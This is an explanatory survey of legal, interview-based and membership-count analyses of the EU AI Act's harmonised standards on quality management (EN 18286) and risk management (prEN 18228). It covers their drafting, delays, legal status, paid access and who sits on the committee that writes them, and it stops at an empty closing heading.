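# Think-tank and academic analyses of the EU AI Act standards on quality management and risk management

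## The two standards and what they do under the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties apply in stages, and the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) puts its full effect in 2028. Apart from outright bans, the heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

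The Act states in broad terms what these providers must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a provider organises itself to comply. prEN 18228, whose prefix marks it as a draft, covers risk management, or how a provider finds, judges and reduces the dangers of a particular system. The same working group writes both standards.

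### High-risk systems and the duties in Articles 9 and 17

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the use its provider intends for it. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if the law requires an independent body to assess that product. Annex III lists sensitive uses. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, a notice from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, gives critical infrastructure, hiring and employment, and law enforcement as examples. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical case.

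Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess whether a product meets EU law. Providers of the other listed systems check their own compliance before going to market, so a standard may be the most concrete external benchmark they have.

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system, a continuous process of identifying, evaluating and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the AI system's life. The provider must ensure that the risk remaining after mitigation (the residual risk) "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), an explainer last updated in July 2025, lists what a standard could add: to whom the risk must be acceptable, who should sit on the team that judges it,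 when to consult the people affected, and how to estimate the residual risk. It contrasts AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million and a laboratory can test for it. It argues that high-risk AI is too varied for such limits and has no comparable record of experience, so the standards will probably have to describe a process that relies on expert judgement.

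Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning documented policies and procedures for ensuring that they comply with the Act. These include a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for design, testing and data management, monitoring of the AI system once it is in use, reporting of serious incidents, and a clear allocation of responsibility among staff. The two standards are linked because the risk management system required by Article 9 must be part of the quality management system. A provider could still have an orderly quality management system but lack a sound method for deciding whether a risk is tolerable.

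### From legal requirement to cited standard

This division of labour comes from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's model of product-safety law, in which legislation sets essential requirements and standards supply the technical detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Pouget and colleagues divide the process of producing one into six steps, from the request to the publication of a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

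The European Commission starts the standard-setting process with a standardisation request, which names the legal provisions to cover and sets a delivery date. The standards bodies may refuse the request but rarely do. The Commission adopted its request for the AI Act, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the final law appeared. It revised the request in June 2025, as M/613, to match the adopted text. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, quality management, data quality, human oversight, logging and cybersecurity.

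JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, the committee had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 more in preparation, many of them unconnected with the Commission's request. Its Working Group 2, "Operational aspects", drafts the two standards discussed here. Experts join through their national standards body, which is their country's member of CEN or CENELEC. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. The experts work towards consensus and may not disclose drafts in progress or discussions about them. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers but do not write text. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the secrecy with the Commission in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development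 of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments in their own countries, submit them and vote. The working group then revises the draft and has to settle conflicting national demands. It may drop a disputed passage, in which case the standard no longer covers everything the Commission asked for. The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on the revised text. After that, only minor editorial changes are possible, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, which readers usually have to pay for.

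A published standard gains special legal effect under the Act only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission does this through an implementing act, once it is satisfied that the text matches the law and the standardisation request. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider who follows the standard is legally assumed to meet the requirements it covers. An authority that doubts the provider's compliance must then show that the provider falls short. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider who relies on its own reading of the law does not get the presumption.

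The scope of the presumption of conformity is less clear for quality management than for risk management. Article 40 of the Act creates the presumption, and in a recital to the revised request the European Commission described it as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. That range includes Article 9, on risk management, but not Article 17, on quality management. Yet the Commission asked for a quality management standard in the same request, and CEN-CENELEC present EN 18286 as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity with Article 17. How much the standard helps its users in court will depend on how judges read Article 40 together with the decision that cites the standard.

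A cited standard also affects whether some manufacturers need an outside assessor. Certain product laws let a manufacturer do without one if it applies harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 9 on risk management. Until there is a cited standard on risk management, or a substitute for one, these manufacturers are largely unable to use the option.

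If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules under Article 41, called common specifications, as a substitute. Pouget and colleagues noted that, as of July 2025, the Commission had not publicly indicated that it meant to use this power.

### What each standard covers

EN 18286 sets requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems. It is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, in any sector. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, lists the contents of the October 2025 draft. Topics include management responsibility, product design, suppliers, system changes and incident reporting, and an annex covers consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. The existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001,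 has goals and definitions that do not match the quality management system the Act requires, which is the European Commission's stated reason for requesting a new standard.

The draft prEN 18228 describes how a provider identifies the hazards of an AI system, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the system's whole life cycle. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *AI Risk Management* reproduces the opening of the May 2026 draft. The draft's scope clause requires providers to set objective risk acceptability criteria, the rules for deciding that the remaining risk is low enough, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Much of the outside criticism concerns the decision to leave those levels to providers.

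### Delay, acceleration and postponement

JTC 21 was late almost from the start and missed the delivery date of 30 April 2025 set by M/593. The revised request moved the date only to 31 August. In June 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, both drafts were still in internal committee ballots and drew many comments. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that later that year the Commission was pressing for the "long-overdue" texts.

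The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures meant to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then return to the working groups for final comments. The boards also agreed that a standard could be published directly after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote. Comments made during the enquiry would be held over for the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, which are the consumer, worker, environmental and small-business groups with EU-funded access to standard-setting. However, skipping the formal vote removes the stage at which national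 bodies can check how their objections were handled.

The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, as CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) shows, and closed at the end of January 2026 without the necessary approval. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that too few national members voted in favour and that they represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments. The working group planned to spend five days in London in early March going through contested responses, and a formal vote followed.

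Sources differ on when EN 18286 was approved. The catalogue entry lists 11 June 2026 as the close of the vote, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June, but the Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July as the date of adoption. The most likely explanation is that these are separate formal steps. The database dates the standard's entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026, following publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

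The risk management standard is well behind. Working Group 2 finished its draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for review before the enquiry, which opened on 7 May 2026. National comment periods differed. The Finnish standards body SFS (2026) took comments until 9 July, while the German round in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) ran from 11 September to 11 November. No enquiry result was public in early December 2026. As of June, the iTeh Standards page forecast publication on 30 March 2027, which is later than the acceleration package's target. If the enquiry vote is positive and CEN and CENELEC skip the second vote, the published standard should stay close to the May 2026 draft, so outside analyses of that draft should still be relevant.

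The delays have also changed the law. The duties in Articles 9 and 17 were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators cited the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

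The same regulation also lets providers scale their quality management to the size of their organisation, provided they keep the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. It requires the Commission to request further standards that let manufacturers satisfy the AI Act and their own product law together. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the Act's risk and quality management into systems that companies already run.

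Whether the extra time is enough depends mainly on prEN 18228, the risk management standard. EN 18286 was adopted in July and cited three months later. If prEN 18228 is published in March 2027 and citation takes about as long, it would be cited at the end of June, about five months before the Annex III duties begin. Pouget and colleagues thought a year of preparation was desirable.

Outside analysts have approached this arrangement in three ways. Legal scholars ask whether the EU may, or should, leave such decisions to private standards bodies. Other researchers interview participants and count committee members to find out who actually writes the standards. A third group compares the standards with the Act and with older product-safety standards to see whether a provider who follows them would protect people's health, safety and rights.

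## Legal arguments about handing rule-making to standards bodies

The legal critique predates both standards. A few months after the Commission published its 2021 proposal, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described CEN and CENELEC in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) as arguably the most important actors in the law, although it did not mention them. JTC 21 had barely begun work, so their argument is about harmonised standards in general. Much of the later scholarship builds on it.

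### How a voluntary standard becomes the working rule

A provider may legally ignore a harmonised standard and work out for itself what the Act requires. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought few would, because following the standard is cheaper and safer, and essential requirements are often too broad to apply directly. The draft Act also required providers to take harmonised standards into account when managing risk, even if they chose not to follow them. The two scholars therefore concluded that the real rule-making would probably happen in the standards bodies.

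The legislators dropped that instruction from the final Article 9. Under Article 17, however, a provider that does not fully apply the relevant harmonised standards must still document how it will comply instead, so the standards remain the point of comparison even for providers that depart from them.

Later work reached the same view. De Vries, Kanevskaia and de Jager (2023), in *Internal Market 3.0*, described the European standards bodies as de facto regulators of AI. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, drew on a June 2023 opinion by Laila Medina, an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, whose advice the Court need not follow. Medina considered that proving compliance without the standard is a commercial risk no manufacturer would accept, and that there are no realistic alternatives because nobody has a financial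 incentive to write competing standards.

Defenders of the system reply that providers may comply by other means. This answers the formal objection, since no authority can penalise a company merely for not using EN 18286, but it does little to answer the economic one. The pressure to use the standards may also differ between the two. Once the Commission cites prEN 18228, a provider who follows it will have a presumption of conformity with Article 9. It is uncertain whether EN 18286 can give the same presumption for Article 17, because Article 40 ties the presumption for high-risk systems to a part of the Act that does not include that article. The claim that standards bind in practice rests on legal reasoning and on experience with other products, and has not yet been tested for either AI standard.

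### The value judgements inside a technical text

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that even ordinary safety standards contain choices, made under uncertainty, about how much risk is acceptable. *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, a document on Veale's website, lists choices that standards bodies would have to make when writing a risk management standard. These include whether the provider must talk to the people affected, what skills assessors need, and how a company should assess a system designed in one country and sold in others with different languages and institutions. The document also distinguishes harms in which someone loses a job or a loan from harms in which a system stereotypes or misrepresents people. If a standard covered only lost opportunities, the provider of a recruitment tool could leave stereotyping out of its risk assessment.

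The people with most at stake in these choices are poorly placed to influence them. Consumer organisations lack the money for long technical negotiations, and most affected communities have no experience of standardisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) raises the same concern. The European Parliament also has no binding veto over the resulting standards. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, is more positive about the existing safeguards and notes that Parliament and the member states may formally object to a harmonised standard. Both accounts are right, because under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, an objection obliges the Commission to decide what to do about the standard but does not determine what it decides.

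### Meroni, Fra.bo and the delegation dilemma

EU law limits how far an institution may delegate its powers. The limit comes from *Meroni*, a pair of 1958 judgments about a scheme for subsidising scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let bodies governed by Belgian private law run the scheme. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the recipient in effect makes policy.

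In *Fra.bo* (2012), the Court held that EU rules on the free movement of goods applied to a German association for the gas and water industry, even though it was a private body. An Italian maker of copper pipe fittings had lost its certification from the association. German law presumed that certified fittings met the national rules, so uncertified fittings were very difficult to sell. The case concerned a national certification scheme, not a harmonised standard, so it is relevant to CEN and CENELEC only by analogy.

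Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius combined the two lines of case law into a dilemma. If the courts review standards bodies because they make public rules in practice, the Commission appears to have delegated rule-making to private organisations, which *Meroni* may forbid. If the courts instead treat standards as optional private documents, the delegation problem disappears, but the courts lose control over texts that companies have to follow in practice. They expected the AI Act to make this conflict acute, since decisions about fundamental rights are hard to describe as clearly defined executive tasks.

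In *James Elliott* (2016), a dispute over defective building material in Ireland, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Gornet and Maxwell explain that the Court relied on the Commission's control of the process. The Commission requests a standard, supervises the drafting, may send the text back and decides whether to cite it. Medina's opinion went further, treating the Commission as the institution that adopts the standard and the standards bodies as preparing it. On that view, the Commission has not handed over any rule-making power, and anyone who objects can challenge its decision in court.

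In *James Elliott*, the Court held that it can interpret harmonised standards, contrary to what De Vries and colleagues wrote. The ruling is a good answer to the charge that standards escape the courts. The answer to the objection based on *Meroni* is less complete. The Court has worked with the system for years without condemning it, but it did not decide in *Fra.bo* or *James Elliott* whether private bodies may settle questions about fundamental rights.

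Much therefore depends on how closely the Commission examines the standards it cites. Gornet and Maxwell, citing the legal scholar Martin Ebers, doubt that it has the technical capacity or the staff for a comprehensive check. However, Hennessy and Mügge found that the Commission, by its own admission, had taken part in working-group discussions on AI standards to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. Their study, *European standardization in flux* (2026), draws on policy documents, conference discussions and interviews with ten people. The finding concerns AI standardisation in general, not Working Group 2 in particular, although that group did send its risk management draft to the Commission before the public enquiry.

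Such involvement makes it more plausible to call the Commission the true author of the standards, but Hennessy and Mügge warn that it may also damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. The more the Commission steers the text, the harder it is to defend it as the independent consensus of experts. By contrast, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre on the digital society, argues that the Act as adopted risks relying too heavily on private governance, both for writing standards and for checking compliance.

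When the Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, it gave potential challengers a specific decision to contest. A member state or the European Parliament can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but a company or campaign group can do so only if it shows that the decision affects it directly. Challengers have two months from publication, plus short extensions under the court's rules, so the deadline had not passed in early December. The Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the standard as in force and mentions no challenge, though a database of regulation might not record one. Even after the deadline, a national court that doubted the decision's validity could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

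EN 18286 would be a fairly weak test of the *Meroni* argument because it mainly concerns how a company organises its procedures. prEN 18228 covers judging risks to people's rights, which involves more of the discretion that worried the Court in 1958, so its citation would be a more natural target for a challenge.

### Standards in place of an outside check

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also found that standards could remove the only independent assessment that the draft required for the sensitive uses now listed in Annex III. Of these uses, only remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, required assessment by a notified body, and only until harmonised standards or common specifications covered the systems. The Commission hoped to have the standards ready before the law applied. The two scholars observed that if this happened, notified bodies appointed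 specifically under the AI Act might never have compulsory work.

The adopted Article 43 largely supports these analyses. Its opening, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, allows providers of biometric systems who have applied harmonised standards to choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* adds that if the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

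The delay in standardisation has so far kept outside assessment in place for biometric systems. A provider's option to forgo the notified body depends on standards for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III, which include risk management. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is in Section 3, so its citation does not by itself release a biometric provider from the notified body. A cited version of prEN 18228 would supply one of the missing standards. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation also adds some public assessment. According to its recitals, the Commission will carry out the pre-market checks on systems that its AI Office supervises, where the law requires third-party assessment.

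It is less clear how much protection is lost when no notified body is involved. Gornet and Maxwell note that accreditation shows a body to be impartial and technically competent, but does not show that it understands fundamental rights. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that knowledge is also lost, because notified bodies see many companies' systems and can tell regulators and standard-setters how the rules work in practice. Where providers assess only themselves, that information may never reach anyone outside the company.

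### What a standard should say about fundamental rights

Scholars who accept that standards will exist disagree about whether they should address rights. Some hold that rights are a matter for the EU's political institutions and do not belong in a technical document. Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer member of the French standardisation committee on AI, argues that standards meant to support the Act should address rights, since the Act treats a system as high-risk partly because it may infringe them, and a provider cannot reduce the system's risks without considering them. Ho-Dac wants people with expertise in rights to help draft the standards, and expects the standards to teach engineers what rights require by explaining the legislator's choices without replacing them.

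Gornet and Maxwell are more sceptical. They argue that whether a system violates someone's rights depends on the circumstances, and that only a court can settle it. They illustrate the problem with fairness measures for facial recognition. One type compares error rates for the groups on which the system performs best and worst, but a slight change in the test can alter the result greatly. Another averages the errors across groups, which is more stable but can hide very poor performance for a single group. A standards body that prescribed either formula would be making a choice that normally belongs to lawmakers and judges, and companies could use a good score to advertise a discriminatory product as fair.

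Gornet and Maxwell would limit what standards cover. In their view, standards may define terms, describe ways of measuring fairness, and set out procedures for managing risk or assigning responsibility within a company, but they should not set a tolerable level of unfairness or fix the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A quality management standard such as EN 18286 fits comfortably within these limits. The draft prEN 18228 also leaves acceptable risk levels open, but has the provider set them. Gornet and Maxwell wanted regulators and judges to decide whether a fairness score is good enough, but under the draft, regulators and judges would normally get involved only after the company had decided for itself.

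*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) considers three ways standards bodies could handle hard ethical questions. They could answer the questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They could write down existing consensus, but that consensus may be wrong, and where there is none the decision passes to developers and users. The paper recommends the third option, "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. This would give the information to people who have a legitimate claim to decide and are close to where the system is used, and would leave the provider less freedom to decide alone. Disclosure helps only if someone can act on it, though, and a rejected job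 applicant who learns a recruitment tool's error rates has no say in whether the employer keeps using it.

A more institutional set of remedies comes from de Vries and colleagues, who see real advantages in the New Legislative Framework, including expertise, flexibility and uniform rules across the EU. They proposed:

- closer oversight by the Commission and Parliament when standards deal with rights or ethics, together with a complaint mechanism for individuals
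- clearer limits on common specifications, with a duty to consult an expert group like the one that advises on medical devices
- votes and funding for groups that represent society, so that a vote against a draft could, for example, lead to consultation of an outside expert

They preferred this to a separate law on AI and fundamental rights, for which they saw no clear legal basis in the EU treaties. Parts of the programme have since become law. The adopted Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 41 now lists the conditions for common specifications, including that the available standards do too little to address fundamental rights. The proposal on votes has made no comparable progress. National standards bodies still cast the votes, and a reform the Commission proposed in 2022 strengthened their position.

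Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, examine bias in training data under Article 10, which JTC 21 covers in standards other than those on quality and risk management. They fear that CEN and CENELEC will write something too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. They do see one advantage over international standard-setting, in that a European committee can draw on EU rights law and need not seek worldwide agreement. They offer no firm remedy, and say that criticising the legislators' choice is easier than finding a solution within the existing framework. Their worry about vagueness also applies to prEN 18228, since one document has to cover both medical devices and recruitment software.

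### Paying to read the rules

It is odd that people must buy harmonised standards if those standards are part of EU law. National standards bodies own the copyright, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius put the usual price at a few hundred euros per standard. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. The Commission refused under an exception that protects commercial interests, including intellectual property, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

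On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that outcome in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people may need a harmonised standard to check whether a product complies with the law. The Commission had to give access to the four standards. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, as CEN and CENELEC soon pointed out. Gornet and Maxwell add that it left unclear whether the EU must publish harmonised standards automatically or only disclose them on request.

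The standards bodies still sell their texts. BSI, the British standards body, sells its edition of EN 18286 as *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), and the distributor iTeh Standards sells CEN's earlier draft, prEN 18286, as a PDF. The Greek standards body has put text from CEN's October 2025 draft on its website for free.

Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, the 2024 judgment gives a worker, researcher or campaign group a strong basis for requesting a copy. The judgment is less useful for prEN 18228, the risk management standard, because the Court's reasoning concerned standards that already had legal effect. Anyone relying on the judgment to read the final version would probably have to wait until the Commission cites that standard, when it will be too late to comment.

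## Interviews and membership counts on who writes the standards

EN 18286 is on sale to the public, but people outside the standards bodies cannot look up who wrote it. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal the identities or employers of other participants. According to the European Commission, even the internal online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Researchers have had to interview willing experts and piece together membership lists from public information. Very little of their evidence comes from Working Group 2, and most of it concerns JTC 21 as a whole or one of its other groups.

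### Why so few unions and campaign groups take part

Christine Galvagna led the earliest of these studies, the Ada Lovelace Institute paper of March 2023. In spring 2022 she interviewed seven people, four of them technologists active in JTC 21: James Davenport of the University of Bath, David Filip of Huawei's Irish research centre, Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young, and Adam Leon Smith of the company Dragonfly. The other three were Philippe Saint-Aubin of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress, and Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the consumer body among the Annex III organisations. Galvagna also reviewed the draft Act and the standards bodies' rules, and in June 2022 she held an online workshop for civil society groups that had stayed out of standardisation.

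Her first finding was that such groups face high barriers. To join as a liaison organisation, a group needs member organisations or businesses in at least four countries, and fewer than a quarter of the workshop respondents had them. Annex III status requires mandates from organisations in two-thirds of EU member states, and none of the respondents had those. National standards bodies are easier to join, but Giovannini said some of ANEC's national counterparts had lost their standing there after missing meetings.

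Time is the other obstacle. A standard in a new field takes close to five years, and Saint-Aubin estimated the work at two to ten hours a month per standard. An expert who skips meetings soon loses the credibility needed to influence the text. None of the workshop respondents was sure their organisation could spare the hours.

Those who do take part may have little influence on the text. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found the confederation's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that six years of work on another standard changed one line. Filip said that industry experts are also lucky to see one to three of their lines survive, so these stories are weaker evidence of unequal influence than they seem. Giovannini's account of a standard for lifts is stronger evidence. Its drafters came mainly from five dominant manufacturers and chose a colour contrast for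 the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission then declined to cite the standard, so the official check worked in that case.

Some of the difficulty lies with civil society itself. Giovannini asked fifteen organisations in a coalition on AI policy how to reword the Act's vaguest requirements, and none replied. Saint-Aubin found that national unions cared more about standards on workplace safety than about AI.

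Later interviews suggest that little had changed by 2024. Between April and October of that year, Mélanie Gornet and the sociologist Hélène Herman interviewed 16 anonymous JTC 21 experts for Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). They first published the results in *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024). Academics told them that universities give no credit for standards, which carry no authors' names, and that travel grants are unreliable. One expert spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. Large companies, by contrast, can assign paid staff, sometimes whole teams. *Generative AI and international standardization* likewise observes that full-time standards experts know the procedures better and so can more easily advance their employer's agenda.

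The EU does fund some groups to make representation more balanced. The Commission puts average annual grants for all standards work, not just AI, at €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents smaller companies, received €1.65 million.

### The question the experts would not answer

Galvagna also found that the JTC 21 experts she interviewed did not think it was their job to say when the remaining risk is "acceptable". Koene said that working groups "dance around" such terms because they feel they have no right to define them. The experts preferred to write procedures and documentation rules that would let public authorities check a system against limits set elsewhere. Filip thought a technical committee could work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by a machine, but could not decide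 how much loss of privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury.

Davenport used hiring software to illustrate the problem. No British or EU law specifies the gender balance of a computer-generated shortlist. Davenport gave no figures, but suppose 70 men and 30 women apply and the software picks ten. If the shortlist mirrors the pool of applicants, it has seven men and three women, and everyone has a one-in-ten chance. If it has five of each, a woman's chance is one in six and a man's is one in fourteen. Both results could be called equal treatment, and the programmer has to choose between them even if legislators leave the question open.

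If the law is vague and the standard doesn't answer the question, the provider has to decide. Galvagna called this a regulatory gap. She did her interviews before the Commission issued its first request, when the experts were still unsure what it would ask of them. But the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 supports her point, because it has providers set their own risk acceptability criteria.

The two findings pull in different directions. If the experts refuse to settle what is acceptable, bringing more campaigners into the room will not settle it either, and Davenport saw no use for them in interpreting those provisions. Other technologists valued them for different reasons. In a group that Koene chaired at the engineering association IEEE, participants from outside computer science had prompted an annex on how bias differs between cultures. Galvagna therefore made three proposals to widen participation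 and two to fill the gap:

- add new categories to Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012, such as privacy, elections and education, with more funding
- open the EU's StandICT grants, which pay individual experts for standards work, to people with a wider range of expertise in rights
- create a civil society hub to train newcomers and follow drafts for groups that cannot attend every meeting
- have the Commission write common specifications, with broader consultation than the standards bodies offer
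- set up a benchmarking institute to work out how to measure risks to rights and what level is acceptable

Only the last two could answer Davenport's question, and only if those in charge were willing to choose. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. The Annex III categories are still the original four.

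Galvagna described her research as inconclusive. Most of the experts she approached declined to talk, most of those who agreed were based in Britain or Brussels, and fewer than half of the workshop's 25 participants answered the polls. She also disclosed that she belonged to ETUC's AI taskforce and that a student-led non-profit she was part of had unsuccessfully applied for liaison status in 2021. Her evidence on barriers therefore comes mainly from people who had faced them. The second finding is better supported, since technologists and a trade unionist gave much the same account.

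### Counting the members

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to establish who sits on the committee. For its report *Bias baked in*, researchers searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21". They added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people they found, companies employed 54 and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The report does not identify the remaining 29.

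More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it. The researchers also examined three national committees that publish their membership. Gornet had a better source for Working Group 4, which deals with foundational and societal aspects of AI. As a member, she could see the group's register, and she looked up each person's employer.

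| Group | People | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, names found online (Corporate Europe Observatory) | 143 | 78, including consultancies | 13 |
| French national committee (Corporate Europe Observatory) | not given | more than half | 4% |
| British national committee (Corporate Europe Observatory) | 89 | more than half | 2 |
| Dutch national committee (Corporate Europe Observatory) | 52 | 30 | not given |
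| JTC 21 Working Group 4, from its register (Gornet) | 218 | almost a third from multinationals | 12 from partner organisations |

Gornet also reports that three in four members of Working Group 4 are private. She counts everyone outside government and academia as private, including trade unions and consumer groups, so her figure does not measure industry's share. No one has published a comparable count for Working Group 2.

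The Commission has given two different accounts of who writes the standards. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, it acknowledged that industry supplied most participants and called this a functional feature of technical work. It had no official statistics. It later told the Ombudsman about a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The full results are on the internal platform, and the Commission did not say how many people had answered.

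Both counts could be roughly right. The campaign group's list includes 36 people from academia, think tanks and civil society, or 25% of the total. If the 24 consultants and the 29 unexplained names all counted as independents or public officials, the share would rise to 62%. That assumption is extreme, but the share depends heavily on how the consultants are classified, and they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

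CEN says JTC 21 has more than 300 members, so the online list also covers fewer than half of them. Consultants have an obvious motive to advertise their role, because they sell their knowledge of standards, but the researchers saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to do so. One of Gornet's interviewees also complained of people who promote their involvement on social media without ever having been active.

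### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that the responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of that answer. It complained to the Ombudsman (case 2025/1974/MIK) that the Commission was failing to ensure transparency and a balance of interests.

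The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, put 13 questions to the Commission. The Commission had earlier stated that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In the letter, Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling in *James Elliott*, which requires detailed monitoring.

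The European Commission accepted in its reply that it must monitor the process. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. But the Commission would not open up the drafting, arguing that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

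The campaign group had also proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude the companies that build AI, whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but it does not apply to requiring experts to name their employers or clients. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect the standards bodies' business model.

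The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot force an EU institution to make them. Publishing the names now would be too late to affect EN 18286, but it could still matter for the risk management standard.

### Companies as users of the standards

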